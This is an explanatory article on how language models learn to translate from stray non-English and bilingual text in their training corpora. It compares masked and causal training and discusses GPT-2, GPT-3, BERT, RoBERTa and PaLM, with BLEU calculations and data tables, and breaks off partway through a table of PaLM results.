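# How machine translation by language models depends on non-English training text, in masked and causal models

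## How a language model comes to translate, and the two ways of training it

Machine translation is the use of computers to turn text in one language into text in another. For decades it required purpose-built systems, which engineers trained on sentences paired with their translations, often millions of pairs. A large language model is a neural network that learns by guessing pieces of text its trainers have withheld. Many of these models can translate, although they aren't built for it and train mostly on text in one language at a time, chiefly English. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that translation systems built from openly available language models were competitive with Google Translate, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in tests on up to 46 languages.

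Some language models can translate even though they were never built for it, and some do it far better than others. The reason could be the text a model trained on or the guessing task it was trained to do. The effects of the two are hard to separate because models that differ in one usually differ in the other. For instance, GPT-3 predicts the next word and trained on a corpus with 7% non-English words, while DeBERTa, also from 2020, fills in blanks and trained on clean English text.

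### What the training text contains

Pretraining is the long first stage of a model's training. The trainers assemble a corpus, which may run to hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network assigns a probability to every candidate for a withheld token, and the training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the correct token more probable. The multilingual share of a corpus is the fraction of its words or tokens that are not in English. GPT-3's multilingual share was 7%, according to its makers' word count in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

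It is a blunt figure. For one thing, trainers often don't feed a corpus to the network in its raw proportions. Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, drew each language i with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σⱼ pⱼ^α

where pᵢ is that language's fraction of all the sentences and α was 0.7 during training. An α of 1 would leave the proportions alone, and smaller values favour the rarer languages. Under this rule a corpus with 95% English and 5% German sentences would supply German 11% of the time.

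The share also doesn't reflect what appears beside the foreign text. A German novel and a web page with German paragraphs beside their English versions count the same way, though only the web page is a bilingual document, one that contains two languages. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, sorted such documents by how the two languages relate. Parallel text puts sentences or paragraphs together with their translation, as in a listing for a Toronto loft in French and English. Doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages were a large source of it. Code-switching text switches languages without translating, as when an English account of a festival quotes the crowd's chant in the local language. The remaining documents mostly mix languages by accident, such as an English page about forest fires that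 contains a French notice about installing Flash Player.

### Two objectives on one short text

Take a parallel document of two sentences:

> Der alte Hund schläft unter dem Tisch. The old dog sleeps under the table.

A causal language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. If the tokens are w₁, w₂ and so on, its loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

causal loss = − Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

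where P is the probability the network gives to the token that actually comes next. Consider the position of "dog". The English before it is only "The old", which hundreds of nouns could follow, so suppose that on this basis the network gives "dog" a probability of 1 in 50. The German sentence also stands before it, and a network that has linked "Hund" with "dog" might give 1 in 2. The loss at that position then falls from about 3.9 to 0.7. Training rewards the link even though nobody has asked for a translation, and the exercise has the same shape as the later task: the German is there, and the English has to follow it word by word.

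Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, measured how much a causal model gains in this way. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on English web documents and their French machine translations. Some models received each document joined to its translation for at least part of training, while another received the documents separately throughout. The researchers then had the models predict fixed sentences from news articles, with and without the matching sentences in the other language. Adding the matching sentences lowered the loss per token by 1.00 to 1.32 in the models trained on joined pairs and by 0.72 to 0.87 in the model trained only on separate documents, after a correction for the effect of unrelated text of equal length. A causal model can evidently learn a good deal of correspondence between languages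 from separate documents, at least when both halves of the corpus have the same content.

The order of the languages in a document affects what a causal model learns. In the example above, the network has no English available when it predicts the German, so the document gives it practice in translating into English but not into German. Kondo, Utsuro and Nagata (2024) tested the effect of order in *Enhancing Translation Accuracy of Large Language Models through Continual Pre-Training*. They continued training a Japanese-English model of 3.8 billion parameters on 20.8 million sentence pairs in different arrangements, then briefly fine-tuned every version on professional translations. The scores below are averages on BLEU, a measure of translation quality explained later, and are comparable only within a column.

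| Arrangement of the pairs | English to Japanese | Japanese to English |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence first | 15.4 | 7.8 |
| Japanese sentence first | 7.3 | 17.0 |
| Half of each | 14.7 | 15.9 |
| Separate blocks of each language | 6.3 | 7.9 |

The model in the last row trained on the same sentences, but without their translations nearby. The sentences helped about as little as pairs in the wrong order.

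A masked language model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In the recipe that Lample and Conneau took over from an earlier model, BERT, the trainers choose 15% of the tokens at random. They replace most of these with a blank, swap some for random tokens and leave a few as they were. With M as the set of chosen positions,

masked loss = − Σ (t in M) log P(wₜ | the text with M hidden)

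If the choice falls on "dog", the network has this to work with:

> Der alte Hund schläft unter dem Tisch. The old ____ sleeps under the table.

The German helps the network fill the blank, but so does "sleeps under the table", and the more the nearby English narrows the choice, the less the network gains from using the German. On another pass the blank may fall on "Hund", with "dog" visible later in the text. The network can therefore learn the correspondence in both directions from one document, whichever sentence comes first. Lample and Conneau used this deliberately, joining parallel sentences and hiding words in both. Adding this training raised average accuracy on a test of logical inference in 15 languages from 71.5% to 75.1%. That is good evidence that masked training can exploit parallel text, though the model only had to classify sentences, not write them.

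Writing is the skill a model practises least in masked training, because it never has to compose a sentence from the beginning with no text to the right. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, got DeBERTa to write by adding blanks to the end of a prompt, filling the first with the model's guess, and repeating. Masked training also learns from fewer positions in the text. Samuel reports that DeBERTa processed about a trillion tokens, but only about 150 billion of them contributed to the loss.

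### What a translator needs

Whatever its training objective, a model that translates German into English has to understand German, write English, and match German words and phrases with their English equivalents. It can learn the first two without translations, from text such as German and English newspapers. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes such monolingual text as "vastly more abundant" than parallel text. Matching is harder to learn. A model can learn it directly from parallel text, and might learn it indirectly from monolingual text if it comes to represent "Hund" and "dog" in similar ways because both appear near words for barking, bones and vets.

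Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, argue that finished models rely heavily on shared representations of this kind. On their account a model reads the source sentence into features common to many languages and writes the target sentence from those features, with little machinery for any particular pair of languages. If so, skill in each language separately should predict how well a model translates between them. They fitted the equation

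BLEU = β₁ × (source-language skill) + β₂ × (target-language skill) + β₀

to the scores of two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, across 18 languages. With results on a multiple-choice knowledge test as the measure of skill, the equation accounted for 74% of the variation in Llama's scores and 51% in Aya's. A further term for the interaction of the two languages added next to nothing.

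That term was only the product of the two skill scores, so it would miss factors such as an unusually large number of French-English documents. A second, stronger analysis gave each language one value as a source and one as a target, based on the translation scores themselves, and these values accounted for 93% of the variation for Llama and 88% for Aya. Skill in the target language also mattered more than skill in the source language, about three times as much for Llama on the knowledge test. Brinton and colleagues suggest that writing fluently may be harder than extracting meaning, but they acknowledge that BLEU, which rewards exact matches in the target language, could produce the imbalance. If the imbalance is real, a corpus with little non-English text should hurt translation out of English more than translation into it.

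Brinton and colleagues make no claim about pretraining data and leave open whether the shared features need parallel text to form. Shao and colleagues examined the role of such text by training models from scratch with and without bilingual documents. They measured how often the network's internal representation of a word was closest to that of its translation. Halfway through the network, the rate was 68.7% with bilingual documents and 55.1% without. For whole sentences, the rates were 93.7% and 92.5%. Monolingual text seems to be enough to align the general meaning of sentences, but individual words are matched less well. When asked to translate a sentence about a hero to "his kids and his wife", the model trained without bilingual documents translated "his kids" as "seine Familie" (his family).

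### Asking for a translation

Getting a translation out of a pretrained model takes a prompt, a piece of text for the model to continue. For example:

```
Translate German into English.
Das Fenster ist offen. = The window is open.
Der alte Hund schläft unter dem Tisch. =
```

This is a one-shot prompt, because it contains one worked example. Without the second line it would be zero-shot, and with several such lines it would be few-shot. Brown and colleagues, who set out these definitions, stress that the model's weights stay the same in every case. The examples change only which continuations are likely, and after the last equals sign the most likely continuation is the English sentence.

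A translation prompt has to convey both that the meaning should be kept and which language to answer in. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by corrupting few-shot prompts. In one version the examples were correct translations into a mix of languages, and in the other they were in the right language but translated nothing. Attention heads carry information between positions in a text, and the researchers looked for heads whose normal activity would restore the right answer. Fewer than 1% of heads mattered much, and those for language and meaning were mostly different. Artificially supplying the average activity of about 1% of the heads of each kind made Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model translate without instructions or examples about as well as it did with an instruction. This suggests that the prompt largely switches on abilities the model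 already has from training. It can also fail to switch on the right language, and wrong-language output, a translation in a language other than the one requested, is a common fault of these models.

### Scoring the result

BLEU, the usual measure, compares a translation with a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the fraction of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same fraction for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. BP, the brevity penalty, is e^(1 − r/c) when the output (c words) is shorter than the reference (r words), and 1 otherwise.

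Suppose the reference is "the old dog sleeps under the table" and a model writes "the old dog sleeps below the table". Six of the seven words match, as do four of the six two-word sequences, two of the five three-word sequences, and one of the four four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so BP is 1, and one reasonable synonym lowers the score from 100 to 48.9.

BLEU scores from different sources are seldom comparable. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, showed that scores depend heavily on settings that papers often leave out. One English-Finnish system scored 22.04 against a single reference translation and 25.25 against two. Changing the tokenisation, here the rule for splitting text into words and punctuation before counting, raised one German-English system's score from 31.2 to 33.0 with no change to its output. In an extreme case, *Considerations for meaningful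 sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) shows one output scoring 25.61 or 10.18 against the same reference, depending on the tokenisation, because the default rule splits off asterisks and then counts them as matching words. Test sets also differ in difficulty, and languages differ in how much they pack into a word, so a score of 30 for translation into Finnish is not equivalent to 30 for translation into English.

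Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a tool that standardises the tokenisation and prints the settings. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers were still copying scores from earlier work without knowing how the text had been processed. Brown and colleagues published two sets of translation scores for GPT-3, computed with different scripts, and only the set in their appendix uses SacreBLEU.

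BLEU also does a poor job of separating a loose translation from no translation at all near the bottom of its scale. If the model's answer were "the old dog rests below the table", no four-word sequence would match, and the plain formula would give 0, the same score as an untouched copy of the German sentence. Real test sets pool their counts over many sentences, which makes an exact zero rare but doesn't remove the problem. The alternative score chrF counts matching sequences of characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit for near misses such as "sleeping" for "sleeps".

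A low BLEU score can be very misleading. Huang and colleagues trained one model on 80 billion tokens of joined English and French documents. It scored 0.24 BLEU, against 17.79 for the model that got the documents separately, although the first model's predictions improved more when it had the matching source text. The researchers also trained a copy of the first model from its 60-billion-token checkpoint, using separate documents for the last 20 billion tokens, and this copy scored 29.46.

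## GPT-2 and GPT-3: translation learned from mostly English text

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a causal language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on WebText, a corpus from which it had tried to remove every language but English. Radford, Wu and colleagues describe the corpus in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only those whose links had a score of at least 3 from other users. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia articles and non-English pages, they had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 could still translate between English and French, though badly.

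### GPT-2 and its 10 megabytes of French

Some pages in WebText contain small demonstrations of translation, which gave Radford and colleagues a reason to try it. One page quotes a man who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". Another gives the inscription "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and its meaning, "Patented without government warranty". The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn many tasks from demonstrations like these, but they didn't test whether such fragments taught GPT-2 to translate. Researchers first examined that question closely with Google's PaLM, the subject of the next section.

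The prompt listed example translations in the equals-sign format shown in the previous section and left the last one unfinished. GPT-2 continued it by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the researchers used the first sentence it generated as the translation. They called this a zero-shot test because the weights stayed fixed, but it was few-shot under the definitions OpenAI adopted a year later for GPT-3.

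On the French-English test set from the 2014 round of WMT, a yearly translation competition, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English to French and 11.5 from French to English. The English-to-French score was slightly below that of an earlier method that replaced each word with its entry in an automatically built dictionary. It may reflect some answers in the wrong language as well as poor French. The French-to-English score beat several early unsupervised translation systems, which learn from separate text in two languages without any parallel text, but the best unsupervised system of the time scored 33.5.

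The result surprised Radford and colleagues, who then ran a language detector on WebText and found about 10 megabytes of French. That is 0.025% of the corpus, and about 500 times less French than researchers normally used to train an unsupervised translation system. At roughly six bytes per word, it is fewer than 2 million words, or the length of fifteen to twenty novels.

The small amount of French in the training text evidently helped the model translate from French more than into it. Radford and colleagues attribute the higher score for translation into English to the model's strong English ability, which fits the later finding by Brinton and colleagues that skill in the target language matters more than skill in the source language.

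### GPT-3 in six directions

OpenAI dropped the language filter for GPT-3 in 2020. Most of the new corpus came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which Brown and colleagues filtered for quality by favouring pages that resembled trusted reference texts. They added an enlarged WebText, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. The corpus was 93% English by word count, and OpenAI had not set the proportions of the other languages.

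OpenAI published a count for each language in GPT-3's training corpus, and *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) used the counts to sort languages by how much of each the corpus contained. French made up 1.82% of the corpus (about 3.6 billion words), German 1.47% (about 2.9 billion) and Romanian 0.16% (about 308 million). (The paper labels the counts as tokens, but their English share of 92.6% matches the 93% that Brown and colleagues give by word count.) Even the Romanian text was more than a hundred times as long as the French text in WebText.

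GPT-3 also had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, so its improvement over GPT-2 can't show how much the extra non-English text contributed. Comparing languages within GPT-3 is more useful, because the model and its training are the same for all of them.

Brown and colleagues used the same equals-sign format, with 64 examples in each few-shot prompt. The table compares GPT-3's scores with the best from three unsupervised systems of 2019 and 2020. The test sets are from WMT 2014 for French and WMT 2016 for German and Romanian. Brown and colleagues chose a BLEU script and tokenisation to make their scores as comparable as possible with those of the earlier systems.

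| Language | Share of words | Into English: GPT-3 | Into English: best earlier system | Out of English: GPT-3 | Out of English: best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.82% | 39.2 | 34.9 | 32.6 | 37.5 |
| German | 1.47% | 40.6 | 35.2 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Romanian | 0.16% | 39.5 | 33.1 | 21.0 | 35.2 |

GPT-3's scores for translating the three languages into English are within 1.4 points of each other, although the corpus held more than eleven times as much French as Romanian. Its score for translating from English into Romanian is far below its scores for the other two languages. If Romanian's small share of the corpus is responsible, it mainly hurt GPT-3's ability to write Romanian.

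The raw scores are only suggestive, however, because BLEU isn't comparable across target languages and the French sentences come from a different year's competition. Comparing GPT-3 with earlier systems on the same test sets partly corrects for this. When translating from English, GPT-3 scored below the best earlier system by 4.9 points in French, 0.1 in German and 14.2 in Romanian. The gap is still largest for Romanian, but it is larger for French than for German, the reverse of what their shares of the training text would predict.

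The size of the Romanian deficit also depends on which systems GPT-3 is compared with. GPT-3 trailed the best supervised systems, which had trained on parallel text, by 13.0 points in French, 11.5 in German and 17.5 in Romanian. Romanian is again last, but by a much smaller margin. This comparison has its own weakness, because the amount of parallel text available to train supervised systems varies by language.

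Test contamination and the choice of scoring script are smaller problems that affect individual scores. Brown and colleagues meant to delete all test material from the training corpus, but a bug left some of it in. They flagged 25% of the German-English test examples as possibly contaminated, with an effect of 1 to 2 BLEU. The matches they inspected were in one language only, mostly snippets about events in the news, so GPT-3 hadn't seen those sentences beside their translations. The choice of scoring script matters about as much. With SacreBLEU, GPT-3's score rises from 39.5 to 41.3 for Romanian into English and from 29.7 to 30.9 for English into German.

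Neither these factors nor an unclear prompt can fully explain the Romanian deficit. With an instruction and no examples, GPT-3 scored 14.1 from English into Romanian. One example raised the score to 20.6, but 64 examples raised it only to 21.0, presumably because the limit by then was the model's translation ability and not the prompt. From Romanian into English, a single example raised the score from 19.9 to 38.6, so the model already had most of the ability and the instruction alone had failed to bring it out. A poor prompt can even remove the usual advantage of translating into English. Without examples, GPT-3 scored higher from English into French (25.2) than from French into English (21.2).

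Text in related languages may also have helped GPT-3 translate Romanian. French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese belong to the same family and together supplied 3.7% of GPT-3's training words. Many Romanian words resemble words in those languages, and a model could use the resemblance to work out what a Romanian sentence means. The resemblance would help less with writing Romanian, which requires the exact word and ending. If so, GPT-3 effectively had more training text for reading Romanian than for writing it.

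### The tokeniser explanation

Brown and colleagues suggest that the weak Romanian results came instead from the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before the network processes it. GPT-3 reused GPT-2's tokeniser, which OpenAI had developed for an almost entirely English corpus.

Byte-pair encoding starts with the 256 possible values of a byte as its units. It repeatedly merges units that often occur next to each other in a sample of text, adding each merged unit to the vocabulary until it is full. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. When the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while most Romanian words remain in several pieces. To write a Romanian word, the model has to get several predictions right in a row, and the pieces may be fragments that appeared mostly inside English words in its training text.

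Measurements on a related model make it doubtful that tokenisation fully explains GPT-3's weaker translation into Romanian. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports tokens per word in Wikipedia articles for several models, including RoBERTa, a masked language model with the same kind of byte-level tokeniser as GPT-2. RoBERTa needed 1.32 tokens for the average English word, 1.81 for French, 2.02 for Romanian and 2.14 for German. German words are split slightly more than Romanian ones, yet GPT-3 matched the earlier unsupervised systems when translating into German and fell 14 points short when translating into Romanian. If fragmentation were the main problem, translation into German should have suffered too. However, German words tend to be long, so tokens per word is an imperfect measure of how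 badly a tokeniser fits a language.

### GPT-3 in Catalan

*On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (Armengol-Estapé, de Gibert Bonet and Melero, 2021) examined GPT-3's abilities in Catalan. Catalan supplied about 35 million of GPT-3's training words (0.018%), a ninth of the Romanian amount. The paper didn't test translation, but it tested reading and writing separately, which helps in interpreting the Romanian scores.

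To test reading, the researchers gave GPT-3 paragraphs in Catalan and asked questions about them in Catalan, without examples. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest GPT-3 scored 38.4, and smaller versions scored between 5 and 17. Two multilingual masked models scored about 67, but the researchers had fine-tuned both on Catalan questions. Both were also pretrained on more Catalan than GPT-3, an estimated 200 million words for one and 1.75 billion for the other.

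To test GPT-3's writing, they gave it twenty Catalan news headlines and took 60 sentences from the articles it produced. They shuffled these with 60 sentences from real news and asked nine people to rate them from 1 to 5 for fluency and correctness, with three ratings per sentence. GPT-3's sentences averaged about 3.8 and the human ones 4.5. A third of GPT-3's sentences scored above the human average, but 13% scored 2 or less, which no human sentence did. These low-scoring sentences contained gibberish, often a mixture of Catalan and English.

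If GPT-3 could write passable Catalan after 35 million words, its Romanian score probably doesn't mean it couldn't form Romanian sentences. But writing freely is easier than translating. A model that continues a headline can keep to words and constructions it has learned well, whereas a translator has to find the Romanian for whatever the English sentence mentions. The Catalan ratings may reflect this difference, since Armengol-Estapé and colleagues report that sentences with a middling score of 3 mostly had faultless grammar but a strange meaning. They also think Catalan probably benefited from its similarity to other Romance languages, so GPT-3 might have done worse after 35 million words of a language with fewer close relatives.

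Whatever its effect on quality, the tokeniser split Catalan sentences into long sequences of tokens, which took a lot of computation to process.

### How much foreign text English corpora contain

The French in WebText was an example of language contamination, non-English text left in a corpus that its makers describe as English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer measured this contamination in six corpora commonly used to train English models. They ran the fastText language classifier on each line and counted the line as non-English if the classifier predicted another language with confidence above 0.6. For C4, a large collection of web pages, they classified only the first 50 million documents, about 14% of the total, and extrapolated to the rest.

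| Corpus | Contents | Non-English tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | English edition | 983,000 | 0.05% |
| BookCorpus | Books | 322,000 | 0.04% |
| Stories | Story-like web pages | 682,000 | 0.01% |
| OpenWebText | Open reconstruction of WebText | 18.6 million | 0.29% |
| CC-News | News articles | 201 million | 1.5% |
| C4 | Filtered web pages | 406 million | 0.22% |

Small percentages of large corpora are still a lot of text. RoBERTa's makers combined the first five corpora in the table, for a total of about 28.5 billion tokens, of which 0.78% were not English:

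0.0078 × 28,500,000,000 ≈ 222,000,000 tokens

BERT, a masked model that preceded RoBERTa, was trained only on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, which included about 1.3 million non-English tokens. The non-English share of RoBERTa's corpus was about 17 times BERT's, and the corpus was ten times larger, so RoBERTa was trained on about 170 times as much non-English text.

How a corpus was collected explains much of the variation in how much non-English text it contains. People edit Wikipedia and publish books in a known language, whereas a web crawl can collect pages in any language. C4 was filtered with a language classifier to exclude non-English pages, but hundreds of millions of non-English tokens remained. Blevins and Zettlemoyer conclude that removing all the foreign text from a large web corpus is probably impossible.

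They checked their estimated counts by reading 200 flagged lines from each corpus. Most lines were entirely in another language. The classifier did worst on Stories, where 55 of the 200 lines were plain English, many of them scraps of dialogue. It also misclassified English with non-standard spelling, such as a line from BookCorpus about "buzzards circlin' ova dem trees". The counts for these corpora are probably too high as a result.

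The opposite error matters more for translation. The classifier judged whole lines, so it would usually count a mostly English sentence that quotes a few words of French as English. The remark about perfume in WebText is one such sentence. The audit found a few translations among the flagged lines, including two in the 200 from OpenWebText, but this method is poorly suited to finding the rest.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer's figures support OpenAI's estimate of the amount of French in GPT-2's training data. They found 2.5 million French tokens in OpenWebText, which is roughly 15 megabytes at the corpus average of about six bytes per token. Radford and colleagues detected 10 megabytes in the original WebText. The two results agree reasonably well, given that the teams used different classifiers on slightly different collections.

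### What the stray text taught masked models

Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested whether the non-English text had affected BERT, RoBERTa and T5, a model trained by span corruption on C4. They used two tasks, neither of which was translation. In the first, BERT and RoBERTa filled in hidden words in Wikipedia articles in about 40 languages. In the second, all three models labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The researchers did the labelling first with a small classifier on top of the unchanged network and then, for BERT and RoBERTa, after fine-tuning the network as well.

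Bits per character, the model's loss divided by the length of the text, measured how well each model predicted the hidden words, and lower is better. In Romanian, the standard-size BERT scored 3.64 and RoBERTa scored 1.95. BERT's training data contained about 20,000 tokens of Romanian, while RoBERTa's contained 30 million. A version of BERT that Google deliberately trained on many languages scored 1.40.

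RoBERTa may have improved on BERT in Romanian because it is a better model overall, rather than because it saw more Romanian text. Its improvement was proportionally larger in English, where the figure fell by more than half, from 1.29 to 0.60.

Comparing languages within a single model avoids this problem. Blevins and Zettlemoyer ranked the languages by how much text in each the model was trained on and by how well it performed in each, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the table, a positive number always means that more text went with better performance.

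| Model (standard size) | Hidden words | Word labelling, unchanged network | Word labelling, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| T5 | not tested | 0.13 | not tested |

The relationship is strong for RoBERTa, and stronger than the one between performance and a language's grammatical similarity to English, which was about 0.3. It is weaker for BERT, and the figures of 0.26 for BERT and 0.13 for T5 could be due to chance.

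Blevins and Zettlemoyer partly blame tokenisers for the weaker results. BERT and T5 replace characters missing from their vocabularies with a placeholder, which destroys the information. This happened to about 40% of the tokens in Greek and Arabic text with T5's tokeniser. When the researchers left out languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, T5's correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.31. RoBERTa's byte-level tokeniser can represent any text. So can the tokeniser used by GPT-2 and GPT-3, although it is inefficient outside English.

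These results make it likely that masked models learn something about a language from small amounts of stray text. They give little evidence about whether such models could translate. A model needs some knowledge of German to label German nouns and verbs, but it doesn't have to match German words with English ones or write a sentence in either language.

The correlations also can't prove that the stray text was the cause. Blevins and Zettlemoyer propose testing this by retraining the models on text that is certain to be English, but they consider the experiment nearly unworkable because the available classifiers make too many mistakes and nobody could check billions of lines by hand.

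More recent work indicates that contamination isn't the only source of links between languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) finds that the internal representations of models each trained on a single language line up across languages. In a check of 5,000 lines from each training corpus, only 0.08% of the French lines were English, which limits the English in a 1,000-megabyte French corpus to about 1 megabyte. The smallest English corpus for which the study measured any alignment was 5 megabytes, so the paper argues that contamination can't account for the result. The Swahili corpus contained more English, at 1.54%, and the paper treats the results for such languages more cautiously.

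If representations of different languages tend to converge, a model may need little text in a new language to connect it to English. That would help explain how GPT-2 could translate with only 10 megabytes of French in its training data. It would still have needed some French, because English text alone could not teach it which French words to write.

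## PaLM: counting the bilingual text and taking it out

OpenAI published no count of the translations in the training text of GPT-2 or GPT-3. Google researchers did so for PaLM, a causal language model with 540 billion parameters that the company introduced in 2022. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, half of them from social media conversations, 27% from web pages, and the rest from books, Wikipedia, news and computer code. Google had not deliberately included translations, and *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (Luo, Ratnakar and Foster, 2023) describes models of this type as trained on "multilingual but not parallel text".

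Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found that PaLM's training corpus contained tens of millions of translated sentences. They use the term "incidental bilingualism" for bilingual text that enters a training corpus unintentionally. After counting this text, they trained smaller models with and without it to see how much the models' ability to translate depended on it.

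### Finding the bilingual text

Google trained PaLM on blocks of 2,048 tokens, made by joining short documents and cutting up long ones. Briakou and colleagues split the blocks at the document boundaries and called each piece an instance, so an instance is either a whole document or a fragment of one. If a French paragraph and its English translation ended up in different blocks, PaLM never processed them together, so the count rightly excludes them.

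A program called CMX then labelled every token in every instance with a language. It worked with characters instead of tokens for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. An instance counted as bilingual if it had an unbroken run of at least 10 English tokens and another run of at least 5 tokens in one of 44 other languages. English had the higher threshold because CMX tends to label foreign words as English. An instance did not count as bilingual if CMX failed to identify the language of more than 10% of its tokens.

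These rules miss short passages. The two-sentence document about the old dog, used earlier to compare the training objectives, would not meet them because its English half is only seven words long, though a longer English page that quoted the German sentence would.

By this test, 1.4% of PaLM's training instances were bilingual. Briakou and colleagues read a sample of 100 instances that CMX had labelled as French and English, and sorted them by how the French text and the English text were related.

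| Relation between the two languages | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text on the same page | 24 | A French biography of Picasso next to an English blog post |
| Names and references | 21 | An English history of mechanics that cites Lagrange's essays by their French titles |
| Code-switching | 10 | A forum exchange, half in French, about a video game that won't play its opening film |
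| Translation | 20 | The abstract of a mathematics paper in English and French |
| Related meaning without direct translation | 20 | English literary criticism that quotes a French novel in support of its claims |
| Detection error | 5 | Mostly text in some language other than French or English |

Only a fifth of the sample contained ordinary translations, but a model could also learn about translating from some of the related text. In one forum thread, a learner asks how to apologise in French for having been disorganised. Another user suggests a sentence, and they then discuss whether "désorganisé" sounds like a criticism of someone's character.

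### Mining the translated sentences

The next step was to find the translations automatically. A program split each bilingual instance into sentences and gave each sentence the language of most of its tokens. A second program, LaBSE, turned each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. LaBSE is designed to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors even when they are in different languages. The researchers compared two vectors x and y by their cosine distance:

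distance = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The search started from the language with fewer sentences, matched each sentence to the closest one in the other language, and kept the pair if the distance was below 0.6. Further filters removed very short and very long sentences, pairs in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other, and pairs with almost identical spelling. The two sentences also had to be in different languages according to a separate language detector.

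Briakou and colleagues found at least one translated pair in 0.34% of PaLM's training instances, with pairs for all 44 languages. They give the total as more than 30 million pairs, although their figures for the individual languages add up to 28.2 million. French had 6.6 million, German 5.8 million and Spanish 5.7 million, together nearly two thirds of the 28.2 million. Gujarati had the fewest, at 5,333.

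These figures understate how much parallel text PaLM was trained on. The search covered only pairs with English on one side, and it could not detect translations of single words or phrases, such as the remark about "parfum" in GPT-2's corpus. The counts also don't show when in training the pairs appeared, which can matter a great deal. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model given all its parallel text at the start of training could no longer translate by the end.

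Of the text in the instances with translations, 45% came from web pages, about a quarter from books, and only 15% from social media, the largest part of the corpus. Briakou and colleagues describe the books as "presumably English", so corpus builders can evidently include a good deal of parallel text through sources they think of as monolingual.

A distance of 0.6 is a fairly loose standard, so some of the mined pairs might not have been real translations. The search flagged 29% of the bilingual French-English instances, compared with 20% in the hand-checked sample, which suggests that it also picked up some paraphrases. To check the quality of the mined pairs, Briakou and colleagues trained conventional translation systems from scratch on the French-English ones and compared them with systems trained on pairs from WMT 2014, the competition that supplied the French test for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

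They scored every system on FLORES-101, a set of English Wikipedia sentences that translators have put into many languages. All the PaLM results below also use this set, with 1,012 sentences per language and SacreBLEU scores.

| Maximum distance | Mined pairs | BLEU with mined pairs | BLEU with as many WMT pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1 million | 33.7 | not tested |
| 0.6 | 3.3 million | 37.3 | 38.1 |
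| 0.3 | 1.5 million | 38.4 | 36.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 million | 36.3 | not tested |

At the 0.6 threshold, the mined pairs were nearly as useful as the same number of WMT pairs. Loosening the threshold to 0.9 added millions of pairs but lowered the score, so most of the extra pairs were probably bad. With all 40.8 million WMT pairs, the system scored 42.0.

PaLM scored 47.2 from French into English with five examples in the prompt, about 10 points more than the conventional system trained on the pairs from PaLM's corpus. That system was far smaller than PaLM, so the difference doesn't show exactly what else PaLM learned from. But the pairs alone weren't enough to produce translation of PaLM's quality, at least in a small network.

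### Why more text in a language also means more translations

The languages with the most text in the corpus also had the most translations. Across the 44 languages, the number of monolingual instances had a correlation of 0.944 with the number of bilingual instances and 0.938 with the number containing translations. Briakou and colleagues conclude that the amount of monolingual text in a language is enough to roughly predict the amount of parallel text.

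This makes it hard to interpret any comparison between languages. If a model translates better from the languages that were more common in its training text, it may have learned those languages better, or it may have seen more translations from them. The amount of text in a language and the number of translations from it rise together, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. GPT-3's poor results in Romanian are hard to interpret for the same reason. Its corpus probably had little Romanian text in general and few Romanian sentences with English translations beside them, and either shortage could be responsible.

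The correlations use the logarithms of the counts, and on that scale even large differences between languages can look small. Five languages with similar amounts of monolingual text in PaLM's corpus show how much the number of pairs could vary. The table gives PaLM's BLEU scores with five examples. These scores are easier to compare across languages than most BLEU scores, because every row uses the same English reference sentences.

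| Language | Monolingual instances | Mined pairs | Into English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 9.3 million | 738,000 | 46.8 |
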